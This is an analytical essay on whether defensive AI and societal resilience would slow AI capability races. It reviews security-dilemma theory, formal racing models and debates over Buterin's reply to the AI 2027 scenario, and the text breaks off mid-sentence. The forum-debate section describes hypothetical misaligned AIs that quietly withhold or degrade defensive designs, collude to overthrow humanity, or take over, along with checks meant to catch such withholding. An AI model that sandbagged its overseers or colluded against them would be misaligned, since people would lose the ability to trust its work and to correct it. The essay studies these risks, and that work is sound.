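# Does societal resilience from defensive AI lower the stakes of capability races?

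## The claim, the opposing claim and what each assumes

A capability race is a competition between firms or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first, in which each side's speed pushes the others to hurry. Researchers worry about such races mainly because hurrying reduces safety. A developer that spends three extra months testing a system may lose its lead to one that does not. Most proposals for slowing a race act on the competitors, through treaties, regulation or agreements between companies. Another proposal is to protect everyone else. Its proponents reason that if hospitals, power grids and electorates could withstand the attacks that powerful AI makes possible, reaching that AI first would give the winner less power over others, rivals would have less to fear from losing, and the race would slow. Critics argue that the same protection would have the opposite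 effect, because a developer who believes that society can absorb a mistake has less reason to avoid making one.

### Firms and states

Firms compete for customers, investors and staff, while states compete for economic strength and military power, sometimes against countries they may have to fight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups both under competitive dynamics, since either may release unsafe systems in the rush for advantage. But the difference matters a good deal for resilience. A government that loses to a hostile state might expect it to shut down a city's water supply, while a company that loses to a competitor loses sales and perhaps its independence.

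Writers disagree about which race is under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States. The same paper cites journalists who found that every private conversation with senior Biden administration officials came back to China. Both accounts can be true, because a government that believes it is in a race will act accordingly, whether or not its rival agrees.

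Countries also compete in AI in ways other than building the best model. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, lists five national races. Countries compete to reach AGI, adopt AI across their economies, dominate the world market for it and use it militarily, and they share an interest in avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. A country could slow down in one of these races and speed up in another.

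### What a competitor stands to win or lose

For one competitor, the stakes of a race are the difference between winning and losing. They equal *P* + *F*, where *P* is the prize for winning and *F* is the harm it fears if a rival wins, both measured against a world in which nobody pulls ahead. A competitor that expects to gain little from winning can therefore still have strong reasons to hurry if it expects a rival's victory to harm it badly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

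Much of the answer depends on first-mover advantage, the extra benefit a competitor gets from reaching a capability first rather than later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between states and represents this advantage on a scale from 0, where the order of arrival makes no difference, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

Resilience can act directly on only some parts of the stakes:

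| Part of the stakes | Example | Direct effect of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Prize: income and growth | Sales of the leading model, faster research | Little or none |
| Prize: power to coerce | Threatening a rival's electricity supply | Shrinks if the rival's defences hold |
| Feared loss: attack | A rival disables one's own networks | Shrinks if one's own defences hold |
| Feared loss: displacement | Customers and industries go elsewhere | Little or none |
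| Feared loss: a rival's accident | A rival's hurried system does harm across borders | Shrinks only if defences work against that system |

Resilience barely changes the stakes for a firm that races for revenue. Its effect also depends on whose defences improve. A country that hardens its own networks reduces both the loss it fears and what its rival could gain from winning the race. But the rival is as exposed as before, and may be more frightened if it suspects that the country now feels safe enough to attack.

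### Resilience and defensive AI

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from attacks and accidents, whoever or whatever causes them. The fullest recent account is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It groups protective measures by function. Some reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand, some keep essential services going during it, some restore normal life afterwards, and some change the system so that the next shock does less damage. Against a cyberattack, for example, a hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected machines while backup systems keep running, rebuild its records from offline copies, and report the incident so that others can close the same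 gap.

Little of that requires AI. Defensive AI, the narrower term, means AI that people use to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm. In cybersecurity, Google's Big Sleep system looks for software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Bengio and colleagues relay a report that it helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen each request for dangerous genetic sequences before filling it, with or without AI. In the area of information, Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumours on the user's own phone.

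Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work in an AI context, and drew their examples from older dangers that did not involve AI. They also warn that defensive work can help attackers. A tool that finds software flaws for defenders to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder. The result depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack. According to one study they cite, attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it.

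*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities developers create and how widely these spread. That is a sensible way to compare protective measures, but the dispute about races is over whether developers would change their plans once society was better protected.

### Three dangers

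Arguments about resilience often conflate three dangers: attack by a rival state, misuse by small groups such as terrorists or criminals, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds all three in an earlier strategy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which proposed that states contain them by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr considers that threat neither credible nor stabilising. He suggests that the real danger may be a growing number of separate attacks and accidents, few of them the work of rival great powers, rather than one state's sudden dominance.

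Protection from each of the three dangers affects the race differently. Protection from a rival state reduces the feared loss, as the calming argument requires. Protection from small groups reduces that fear much less, since few governments race to get a better model before terrorists do, but it makes releasing a powerful model widely less dangerous. Loss of control harms others besides the developer, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats it as a public harm that falls on the developer and its rival alike. Protection from it makes an accident less harmful to whoever is rushing.

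One measure may help against all three. A well-defended power grid is harder to break into for a foreign army, a criminal gang or a runaway AI system. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, lists three ways in which an AI might take over the world (hacking, an engineered plague and persuasion) and matches each to a field of defence. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, however, one commenter conceded that society might cope with weaker AI systems whose aims had gone wrong, but not if the most powerful systems were among them. Bengio and colleagues give examples of measures against biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and deceptive media, but none specifically against loss of control. The closest is a general recommendation to keep people involved in critical functions so that these continue when AI systems fail.

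### The calming argument

Buterin and Mazarr, among others, hope that resilience could make rivals less afraid of one another. The full argument that it would also slow a race has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Societies build defences that work. Exercises, simulated attacks and incident records can test this. There is some reason for doubt: Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for them. Attackers may also move first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which favours resilience, grants that an attacker need not go through the slow business of organisational adoption.
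2. A lead in AI then buys less power to harm others. The most direct test sets the newest models against well-defended targets and measures how long any advantage lasts. Past leads in weapons technology offer a looser comparison.
3. Rivals fear losing less. This link concerns beliefs, so working defences are not enough; leaders have to know about them and trust them. Official documents, interviews and surveys are the natural evidence, ideally from both before and after defences improved.
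4. They hurry less. That follows only if fear was a large part of what drove them. Formal models can show when it should follow, and records of spending, training and release dates can show whether it did.
5. They take more care. Time is not the same thing as caution, and a developer could spend the extra months adding features. Experiments can isolate this link. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, so that researchers could see how their choices varied with their position in the race.

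For firms, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives part of the reasoning for the last two links. When first-mover advantage is weak or absent, companies gain less from speed and are less likely to race to the bottom on safety. But the advantage it describes is largely commercial, and better public defences would do little to weaken it.

Some advocates of resilience do not go as far as the fourth link. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient to deter conflict on the way to AGI, and states that it is not a plan to restrict the pace of progress. Mazarr likewise wants continued investment so that the country does not fall decisively behind. Two states might each become confident that the other could not destroy them, rule out a preventive strike, and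 still keep building at full speed. Evidence that resilience makes war less likely therefore does not show that it slows a race.

### The opposing argument

The opposing argument starts from the same defences but considers how they affect the developer's own risks. If defences work, or seem to, accidents and misuse look survivable, so a developer expects to suffer less harm if a hastily built system goes badly wrong. Developers' risk assessments could show whether they reason this way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might do so, by arguing that its model strengthens society's defences enough to be safe on balance, even if some people misuse it.

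When people are better protected, caution seems less necessary and they may take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, and *Notes on risk compensation* applies it to an AI laboratory that pushes capabilities further as safety improves. Experiments and field studies can test for the effect wherever protection changed and researchers could observe how people responded. The results are hard to apply to AI because a driver with a seat belt bears much of the risk personally, whereas a laboratory shares its risk with the rest of the world.

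Finally, the opposing argument assumes that development speeds up. The best evidence would come from developers' decisions, especially cases in which a company trained or released a model sooner and gave better defences as its reason, though earlier release is not quite the same as faster development. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation could let society enjoy more of the benefits of openly released models while reducing the harms. This may well be a merit of adaptation, as they suggest, because if defences remove more danger than the wider release adds, people end up safer even though developers have become less cautious. The opposing argument is stronger where people overestimate their protection, or where defences against today's misuse encourage developers to build systems that those defences could not stop.

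Jackson's essay suggests another way resilience could fail to ease competition. He treats resilience as a competitive asset because a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could later overtake the winner by suffering fewer costly accidents. Coming second in the sprint would then matter less, but governments would have a new reason to press ahead with AI in every other area.

Both chains can hold at once, and then their relative strength decides the outcome. RAND researchers who modelled the race to AGI describe the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks. In a very simple version, hurrying raises a competitor's chance of winning by Δ*p* and its chance of a disastrous accident by Δ*q*. With *A* for the accident cost, hurrying pays when

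Δ*p* × (*P* + *F*) > Δ*q* × *A*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize for winning is worth 60, the feared loss from a rival's win is 40 and the harm from an accident is 200. Hurrying adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 8 to the chance of an accident. The expected gain from hurrying is 20 and the expected harm is 16, so the competitor hurries. If better defences halve only the feared loss, the expected gain falls to 16, which equals the expected harm, and the competitor no longer has a reason to hurry. If the same defences also halve the harm from an accident, the expected harm falls to 8, and the net gain from hurrying is 8, up from 4 without the defences.

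On this simple account, resilience weakens the case for haste only if it reduces the stakes of the race by a larger proportion than it reduces the harm from an accident. This is easiest to imagine for a state that races mostly because it fears attack, and whose new defences would do little against its own runaway system. Resilience hardly changes the stakes for a company that races for revenue, so almost any reduction in the harm from an accident gives the company a reason to go faster.

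## Strategic arguments about defence and fear between rivals

Most arguments about whether defence calms rivals go back to the political scientist Robert Jervis and his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". Jervis wrote about armies, fortresses and nuclear missiles, and wanted to explain why states that only wish to keep what they have so often arm against one another. He attributed this to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no government wants a war, as long as each is unsure what its neighbours will do with their weapons.

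Jervis argued that two variables decide how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence–defence balance, which he broke into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. The answer mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. This mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

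An example with invented numbers shows how the cost of defence affects arms races. One state adds 100 to its military budget. If its neighbour can restore its own safety for half as much, the neighbour adds 50, the first state responds with 25, and the increases shrink until the two have added about 200 in total. If defence is so expensive that each response must be a fifth larger than the last increase, the neighbour adds 120, the first state responds with 144, and the increases keep growing. Jervis concluded that states with reasonable security requirements can probably avoid an arms race when defence has the advantage.

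The other variable is distinguishability, or whether a rival can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. If it can, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions, and governments can agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Jervis thought that a defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, whereas clear distinguishability comes close to abolishing it. He admitted that no simple definition separates the two kinds of weapon, but suggested that a purely defensive one, such as a fort, can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

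Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| Who has the advantage | Can rivals tell defence from offence? | What Jervis expected |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Arms races are likely, and both sides are tempted to strike first in a crisis |
| Defence | No | Each side's arms still worry the other, but both can respond slowly and with restraint |
| Offence | Yes | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone and get warning of aggression, but attack may be easy and defence expensive |
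| Defence | Yes | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so the pressure to race largely disappears |

Fear is only part of what drives a race to build AI, so such a race isn't quite an arms race. Two countries could live in the safest of the four worlds and still race for the benefits of winning.

### Where three AI-era defences belong

Indoor air cleaning, which uses filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, is about as defensive as a technology can be. A filter in a school can't infect anyone abroad, and a visiting inspector can see what it is. Its everyday use against flu and measles should also make it less alarming to rivals. Jervis observed that new transport links alarmed neighbours more when they had no commercial value, because only a military purpose could then explain them. Attackers may already have the advantage in biology, which would for now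 place air cleaning in the world Jervis described where offence is ahead but rivals can tell offensive from defensive technology. Enough air cleaning might move biology into his safest world, where defence is ahead and rivals can still tell the difference. Jervis also noted that criminals wear bulletproof vests as well as police, and a government planning to release a pathogen would likewise want clean air at home, so some suspicion could remain.

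AI that finds software vulnerabilities is much harder for a rival to judge, since it serves intruders as well as defenders. A hidden flaw is useful for attack only while the target doesn't know about it, and Jervis treats this dependence on surprise as the mark of an offensive weapon. A government could show good intentions by reporting every flaw it finds to the software's makers, which would destroy the flaw's value as a weapon and also protect the rival if it runs the same software. But outsiders can't count the flaws a government has kept secret. This technology therefore belongs in one of the two worlds where defence looks like offence, and how dangerous that is depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

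A hardened data centre has thick walls, guards, backup power and perhaps copies of its models at other sites. Jervis counted the hardening of missile silos as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier. With a data centre, a rival can see that the walls are defensive but can't see whether the AI inside is being used, for example, to discover drugs or to plan a cyberattack. Forts can likewise shelter an army preparing to attack. If hardening works, defence has the advantage, but rivals still can't tell it from offence. Jervis thought such a world manageable as long as neither side panics.

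### When both sides invest more

These positions can change without any new invention. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance can shift simply because both sides put more into the contest. One of their models concerns zero days, flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. The program contains *N* flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the number each finds is proportional to its effort. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of usable ones is

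*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to know of 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero. Rising investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, and then helps the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, in which small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones fill it. They doubted that missile defence would follow this pattern, since defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors.

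Some of the cyber model's assumptions favour the defender. It includes no new flaws, although programmers add them all the time, and it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although somebody still has to install the repair. Another assumption works against the defender by leaving out the possibility that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that such an overlap would leave fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about.

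The rising part of the curve is the worrying part for a race. Two rivals could each improve their AI, partly for defence, and both become more exposed because both get better at finding flaws. A country can always protect itself by searching harder than its attacker. If the attacker stays at 50, a defender that goes from 50 to 80 cuts the usable flaws from 25 to 10. But a rival may read that effort as preparation for attack and match it. Rivals who understood the curve might even hurry, since building better AI is the quickest way to reach the safer end.

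Garfinkel and Dafoe drew no conclusion about whether the shift would make arms races more or less likely, because scholars still dispute the link. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, gives one reason for doubt. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace is cheap to maintain. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be small, quick and less costly. States do worst in between, where they need heavy armaments to deter attack and any wars are large. If that is right, a partly completed defence programme could leave two countries worse off than having no programme. The result is about the cost of arms and war, so it doesn't settle how fast anyone would develop AI, but it is a reason not to assume that every improvement in defence makes rivals calmer.

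### Buterin and the AI 2027 scenario

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has for some years advocated defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people rather than AI in general. In July 2025 he applied the idea to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published that April. In one of its two endings, the United States puts beating China ahead of safety, and in 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

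Vitalik Buterin objected that in the scenario, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

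Buterin's account of software resembles the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. He argues that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short run, but once similar tools are openly available, developers can run them on their own code before releasing it. He expects some bugs to survive, mainly in code that nobody's safety depends on. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than mainstream cybersecurity experts.

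All this depends on three conditions that Buterin sets out. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that people stop wanting to defend themselves. Within those limits, he describes the leader's ability to overpower everyone else as a knob that people can turn. AI 2027 treats that ability as fixed at its maximum, so the only hope is that the leading AI turns out to be benevolent.

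If people can limit how far the leader in AI dominates everyone else, the case for winning the race weakens. Someone who believes the leader will inevitably dominate has a reason to help the better side win. Buterin replies that domination by anyone is dangerous, because it removes the countermeasures people would need if the winner's AI turned against them. The loss of these countermeasures makes a "race to beat China" outlook among American laboratories riskier. He also favours slowing superintelligence down, most plausibly through a treaty on advanced computer hardware, and points out that the technology for securing hardware would help inspectors verify such a treaty.

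This is advice about what laboratories ought to do, and Buterin doesn't predict that stronger defences will make them slow down voluntarily. Part of his reasoning could even encourage faster development. He believes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power. That gives a leading country a reason not to pull away, but it also gives a country that is behind a reason to hurry. Buterin says he wouldn't call faster progress at the frontier good merely because it is open source, but a government that took his argument seriously could still conclude that it needed its own near-frontier model.

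### The argument over Buterin's reply

Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his version of 2028, the leading AI companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business, and progress is so fast that defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

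He also distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. France might keep superintelligent hackers from shutting down its power grid and still face the robots and drones of an AI that controlled American and Chinese industry.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thought a six-month gap was less serious. He argued that building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would itself take years, which leaves time for defenders who are half a year behind. He therefore concluded that governments should avoid merging their AI efforts into a single project. Neither he nor Kokotajlo had data on how long a takeover would take. If six months is enough for the leader to dominate everyone, the runner-up's defences won't make losing much less frightening, but if the leader needs years, the runner-up can worry less about coming second.

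Abram Demski, another AI researcher, raised a different problem in the LessWrong discussion. The best AIs would design the defences, and if they were misaligned and working together, they could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version. Having more companies might not help, since they would train their models with similar methods and data. Davidson replied that an AI holding back its best ideas would risk exposure. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. He admitted that a real company probably wouldn't make that much effort.

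Kokotajlo thought the check would fail even if somebody tried it. An AI could advertise its work on many impressive defences while neglecting the few that mattered, and people wouldn't agree on what its omissions meant. He compared this with OpenAI today. Many people want the company to set stronger limits on its own power, but they disagree about which limits, so its failure to adopt any particular one doesn't prove anything.

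They also disagreed about whether several untrustworthy AIs would be safer than one. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expected the AIs to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why one AI wouldn't betray the others to humans for a reward, since humans can back their promises with courts and contracts. Finnveden thought that humans probably wouldn't offer enough, and that beyond some level of AI capability they couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth.

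Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, hadn't read Buterin's essay when he commented, but he posted a more general challenge to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. He noted that when some chatbot users developed delusions, nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He added that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Two examples can't show that societies never prepare, and defences that arrive late still help against later attacks. But late defences do little to reduce the pressure to race, because a government deciding this year whether to hurry will consider the protection it has or confidently expects to have soon.

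Despite their disagreement, Kokotajlo and Buterin both rejected the idea that building one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only path forward. Kokotajlo preferred international agreements on AI development and believed they could work even if offence generally beats defence. In his view, slowing the race doesn't require resilience, and governments shouldn't wait for it before they negotiate.

### Sabotage or resilience

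Another strategy relies on AI projects being easy to damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They say that this kind of deterrence may soon exist anyway, because states already have the means and the motive, and that governments should try to keep it stable.

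Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues criticised this idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr repeated the objections when he proposed his own strategy in 2026. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is too poor to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. In his view, the threat would make each side more paranoid about the other, and it might make a state go faster, because whoever reaches superintelligence first could block the attack.

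He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress elsewhere and gets better at identifying who or what caused an incident.
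- **Continued investment.** It keeps up in AI so that it never feels desperate.
- **Resilience.** It protects its infrastructure, trains its population, and hides, disperses and hardens its AI facilities.

Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. In his reading of the Cold War, peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, and on both sides knowing this. He wants states to have the same confidence with AI, so that none would think it could use a sudden advance to attack without facing retaliation.

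The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive in small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete superiority. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. He concedes that leaders act on what they believe, and that belief in a fast, all-or-nothing transition could still be destabilising. Jervis made a similar point about 1914, when most leaders wrongly expected attack to succeed quickly.

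Hardening AI projects against sabotage could remove a useful deterrent to hurrying. In the invented example from the previous section, hurrying brought a competitor an expected gain of 20 and an expected harm from accidents of 16. If hurrying also carries a 10 per cent chance of provoking sabotage that does harm of 50, the expected harm rises to 21 and the competitor holds back. If hardening removes the risk of sabotage, hurrying becomes worthwhile again, unless hardening also cuts the competitor's feared loss from a rival's victory from 40 to less than 20.

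Mazarr argues that the threat of attack or sabotage never slowed the AI race. If nobody can carry out the threat, hardening facilities against it loses very little, and if the threat makes states rush to finish first, it doesn't slow them. This is persuasive about bombing campaigns but less so about covert sabotage, because a few well-placed people might spoil a training run without hitting hundreds of targets, and good security would stop them. His argument also weakens his case for dispersing and concealing American AI facilities, which need less protection from large attacks if such attacks are already impractical.

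Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China also hides parts of its AI, both will know less, and each will find it harder to tell a defensive programme from a bid for dominance. In Jervis's terms, hiding facilities may strengthen defence while reducing distinguishability. Walls and spare capacity don't have this drawback, so they fit better with a policy of reassurance.

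Frelinger and Mueller's proposal has a similar problem. They want the United States to become more resilient, but also to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled military forces. A rival has less reason to worry about a backup power supply than about a system designed to defeat its drones, even if US planners regard both as defensive.

### When only one side is protected

A country that protects only itself may frighten its rival, which is still as exposed as before but can no longer count on being able to retaliate in the same way. Jervis described the same effect in nuclear strategy. When peace depends on each side's ability to hurt the other, a state that shields its own population is freer to change the existing order. Some arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities for this reason.

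A defence can also free its owner to act elsewhere. Jervis cites a remark that Churchill attributed to Germany's foreign minister in 1936. The minister expected the countries of Central Europe to feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter German territory. Although the fortifications couldn't move, they made other countries less safe because it was harder for France to come to their aid.

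Governments that build defences are often slow to notice this effect. In 1949, while the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said it was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis thought this reasoning dangerous, because a state that regards its own measures as plainly innocent will treat a rival's objection as proof of guilt. An American official might react the same way if China complained about a national programme to secure the power grid.

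This objection is weaker for most civilian measures, however. Air filters and secure hospital networks don't stop nuclear missiles, so a nuclear-armed rival can still retaliate. A rival would have more reason to worry if it had no nuclear weapons, relied on cyberattacks to deter its opponent, or suspected that the protected country was also improving its missile defences. Mazarr's own goal of secure retaliation implies that each side should be able to survive an attack, but that neither should become so safe that the other could no longer punish one.

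A frightened rival can copy the defences, which would reduce tension, or look for better weapons to get past them. Copying is easy when the defence is a published software repair or a filter that anyone can buy, but much harder when it depends on an AI model that only the leading country has. The rival would then need a comparable model to regain its safety, so one country's resilience would give the other a reason to race. Sharing the defence could prevent this, but an AI that finds vulnerabilities would also be useful for attack. Sharing the repairs instead of the AI would avoid part of this problem, at least for software that both countries use.

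### Losing the sprint and winning later

These arguments treat resilience mainly as a way to reduce fear. It may also affect how much a country gains from being first, and beliefs about that gain seem to influence policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercises can't show that the belief caused the advice, since people who favour aggressive policies may also be more likely to believe in first-mover advantages. But the finding fits the idea that reducing the advantage, or people's belief in it, would reduce the pressure to hurry.

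Jackson argues that the country that loses the sprint to build advanced AI can overtake the winner in the marathon of using it, which is one way the winner's advantage could shrink. Winning the sprint brings a stream of benefits rather than a single prize, along with costs from accidents, misuse and disruption, and the country with the largest total benefit after costs wins overall. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but keeps its costs 5 per cent lower. If AI brings everyone a small net benefit, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. If it brings a small net cost, the winner's losses keep growing while the runner-up makes a tiny profit.

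How soon the runner-up catches up depends heavily on how costly AI is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings benefits of 100 a year, and that the runner-up starts two years late but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. If the winner's costs are 95 a year, it gains 5 a year and the runner-up gains 9.75, so the runner-up's total gain passes the winner's about four years after the winner started. If the winner's costs are only 50, the two gain 50 and 52.5 a year, and catching up takes 42 years. Few governments would accept coming second if catching up took that long. Jackson says that resilience matters less in the more favourable futures, and that his two curves are notional.

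In his illustration, both countries also get the same steady benefits. If one country used an early lead to improve its AI faster than everyone else, its benefits would grow, and a rival with a 5 per cent saving on costs wouldn't catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing such temporary gains from self-reinforcing leads, and raises the possibility that AGI will allow the latter.

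Even on Jackson's assumptions, resilience can make being first more attractive. In the example with costs of 95, a country that starts two years earlier gains an extra 10. If better resilience cuts its costs to 90.25, the same head start gains it 19.5. If costs exceed benefits, an unprepared country does better by waiting, so resilience that makes AI profitable removes its reason to wait. Jackson comes close to saying this when he warns that, in the worst futures, winning without resilience would effectively be losing. A government could take that as advice to build resilience first and then race.

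Whether resilience makes being first less important therefore depends on what a government cares about. The chance to overtake later can ease the fears of a government mainly worried about permanent inferiority, but one that wants the benefits as early as possible gains more from each year's head start when its accidents do less harm. Jackson found that the American and Chinese strategies he examined cover managing AI risk but don't treat it as a source of national advantage, so neither government seems to be relying on overtaking later to make up for falling behind early.

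If governments adopted his view, they would compete over resilience as well. Some of that competition would be harmless or even welcome, because a country that improves its hospitals' backup systems doesn't make its rival's hospitals less safe. But a cost advantage disappears once a rival has it too. A government that saw resilience as a way to win would therefore have a reason to keep its best defensive tools and its lessons from accidents to itself, which would leave its rivals exposed and afraid.

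## Formal models of racing and caution

Verbal argument can't settle whether resilience reduces fear of accidents more than fear of losing. A formal model has to specify what each competitor wants, knows and can do, so readers can see which assumption determines the answer. The models below are used to find equilibria, which are sets of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Their numbers are mostly illustrative and don't predict how a real race will go.

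### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that many later authors have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

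Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then all *n* teams choose

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, they choose *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving enmity removes the risk. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent at full enmity, and halving enmity only brings it down to 60 per cent. A larger *µ* makes every case safer, because cutting corners then gains a team less compared with skill.

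Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams and *µ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak drops precautions to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also drops them. This is in tension with Mazarr's advice that the United States should learn as much as it can about other countries' AI. Extra teams also usually add to the danger, although Buterin and Davidson want several developers near the frontier so that they can check one another. The model leaves out that benefit because the race ends as soon as one team finishes.

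Resilience would do little to *µ* or *n*. It acts on enmity, and can push it either way, because *e* is a ratio. It equals the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the terms used earlier, with *P* for the prize, *F* for the feared loss and *A* for the accident cost,

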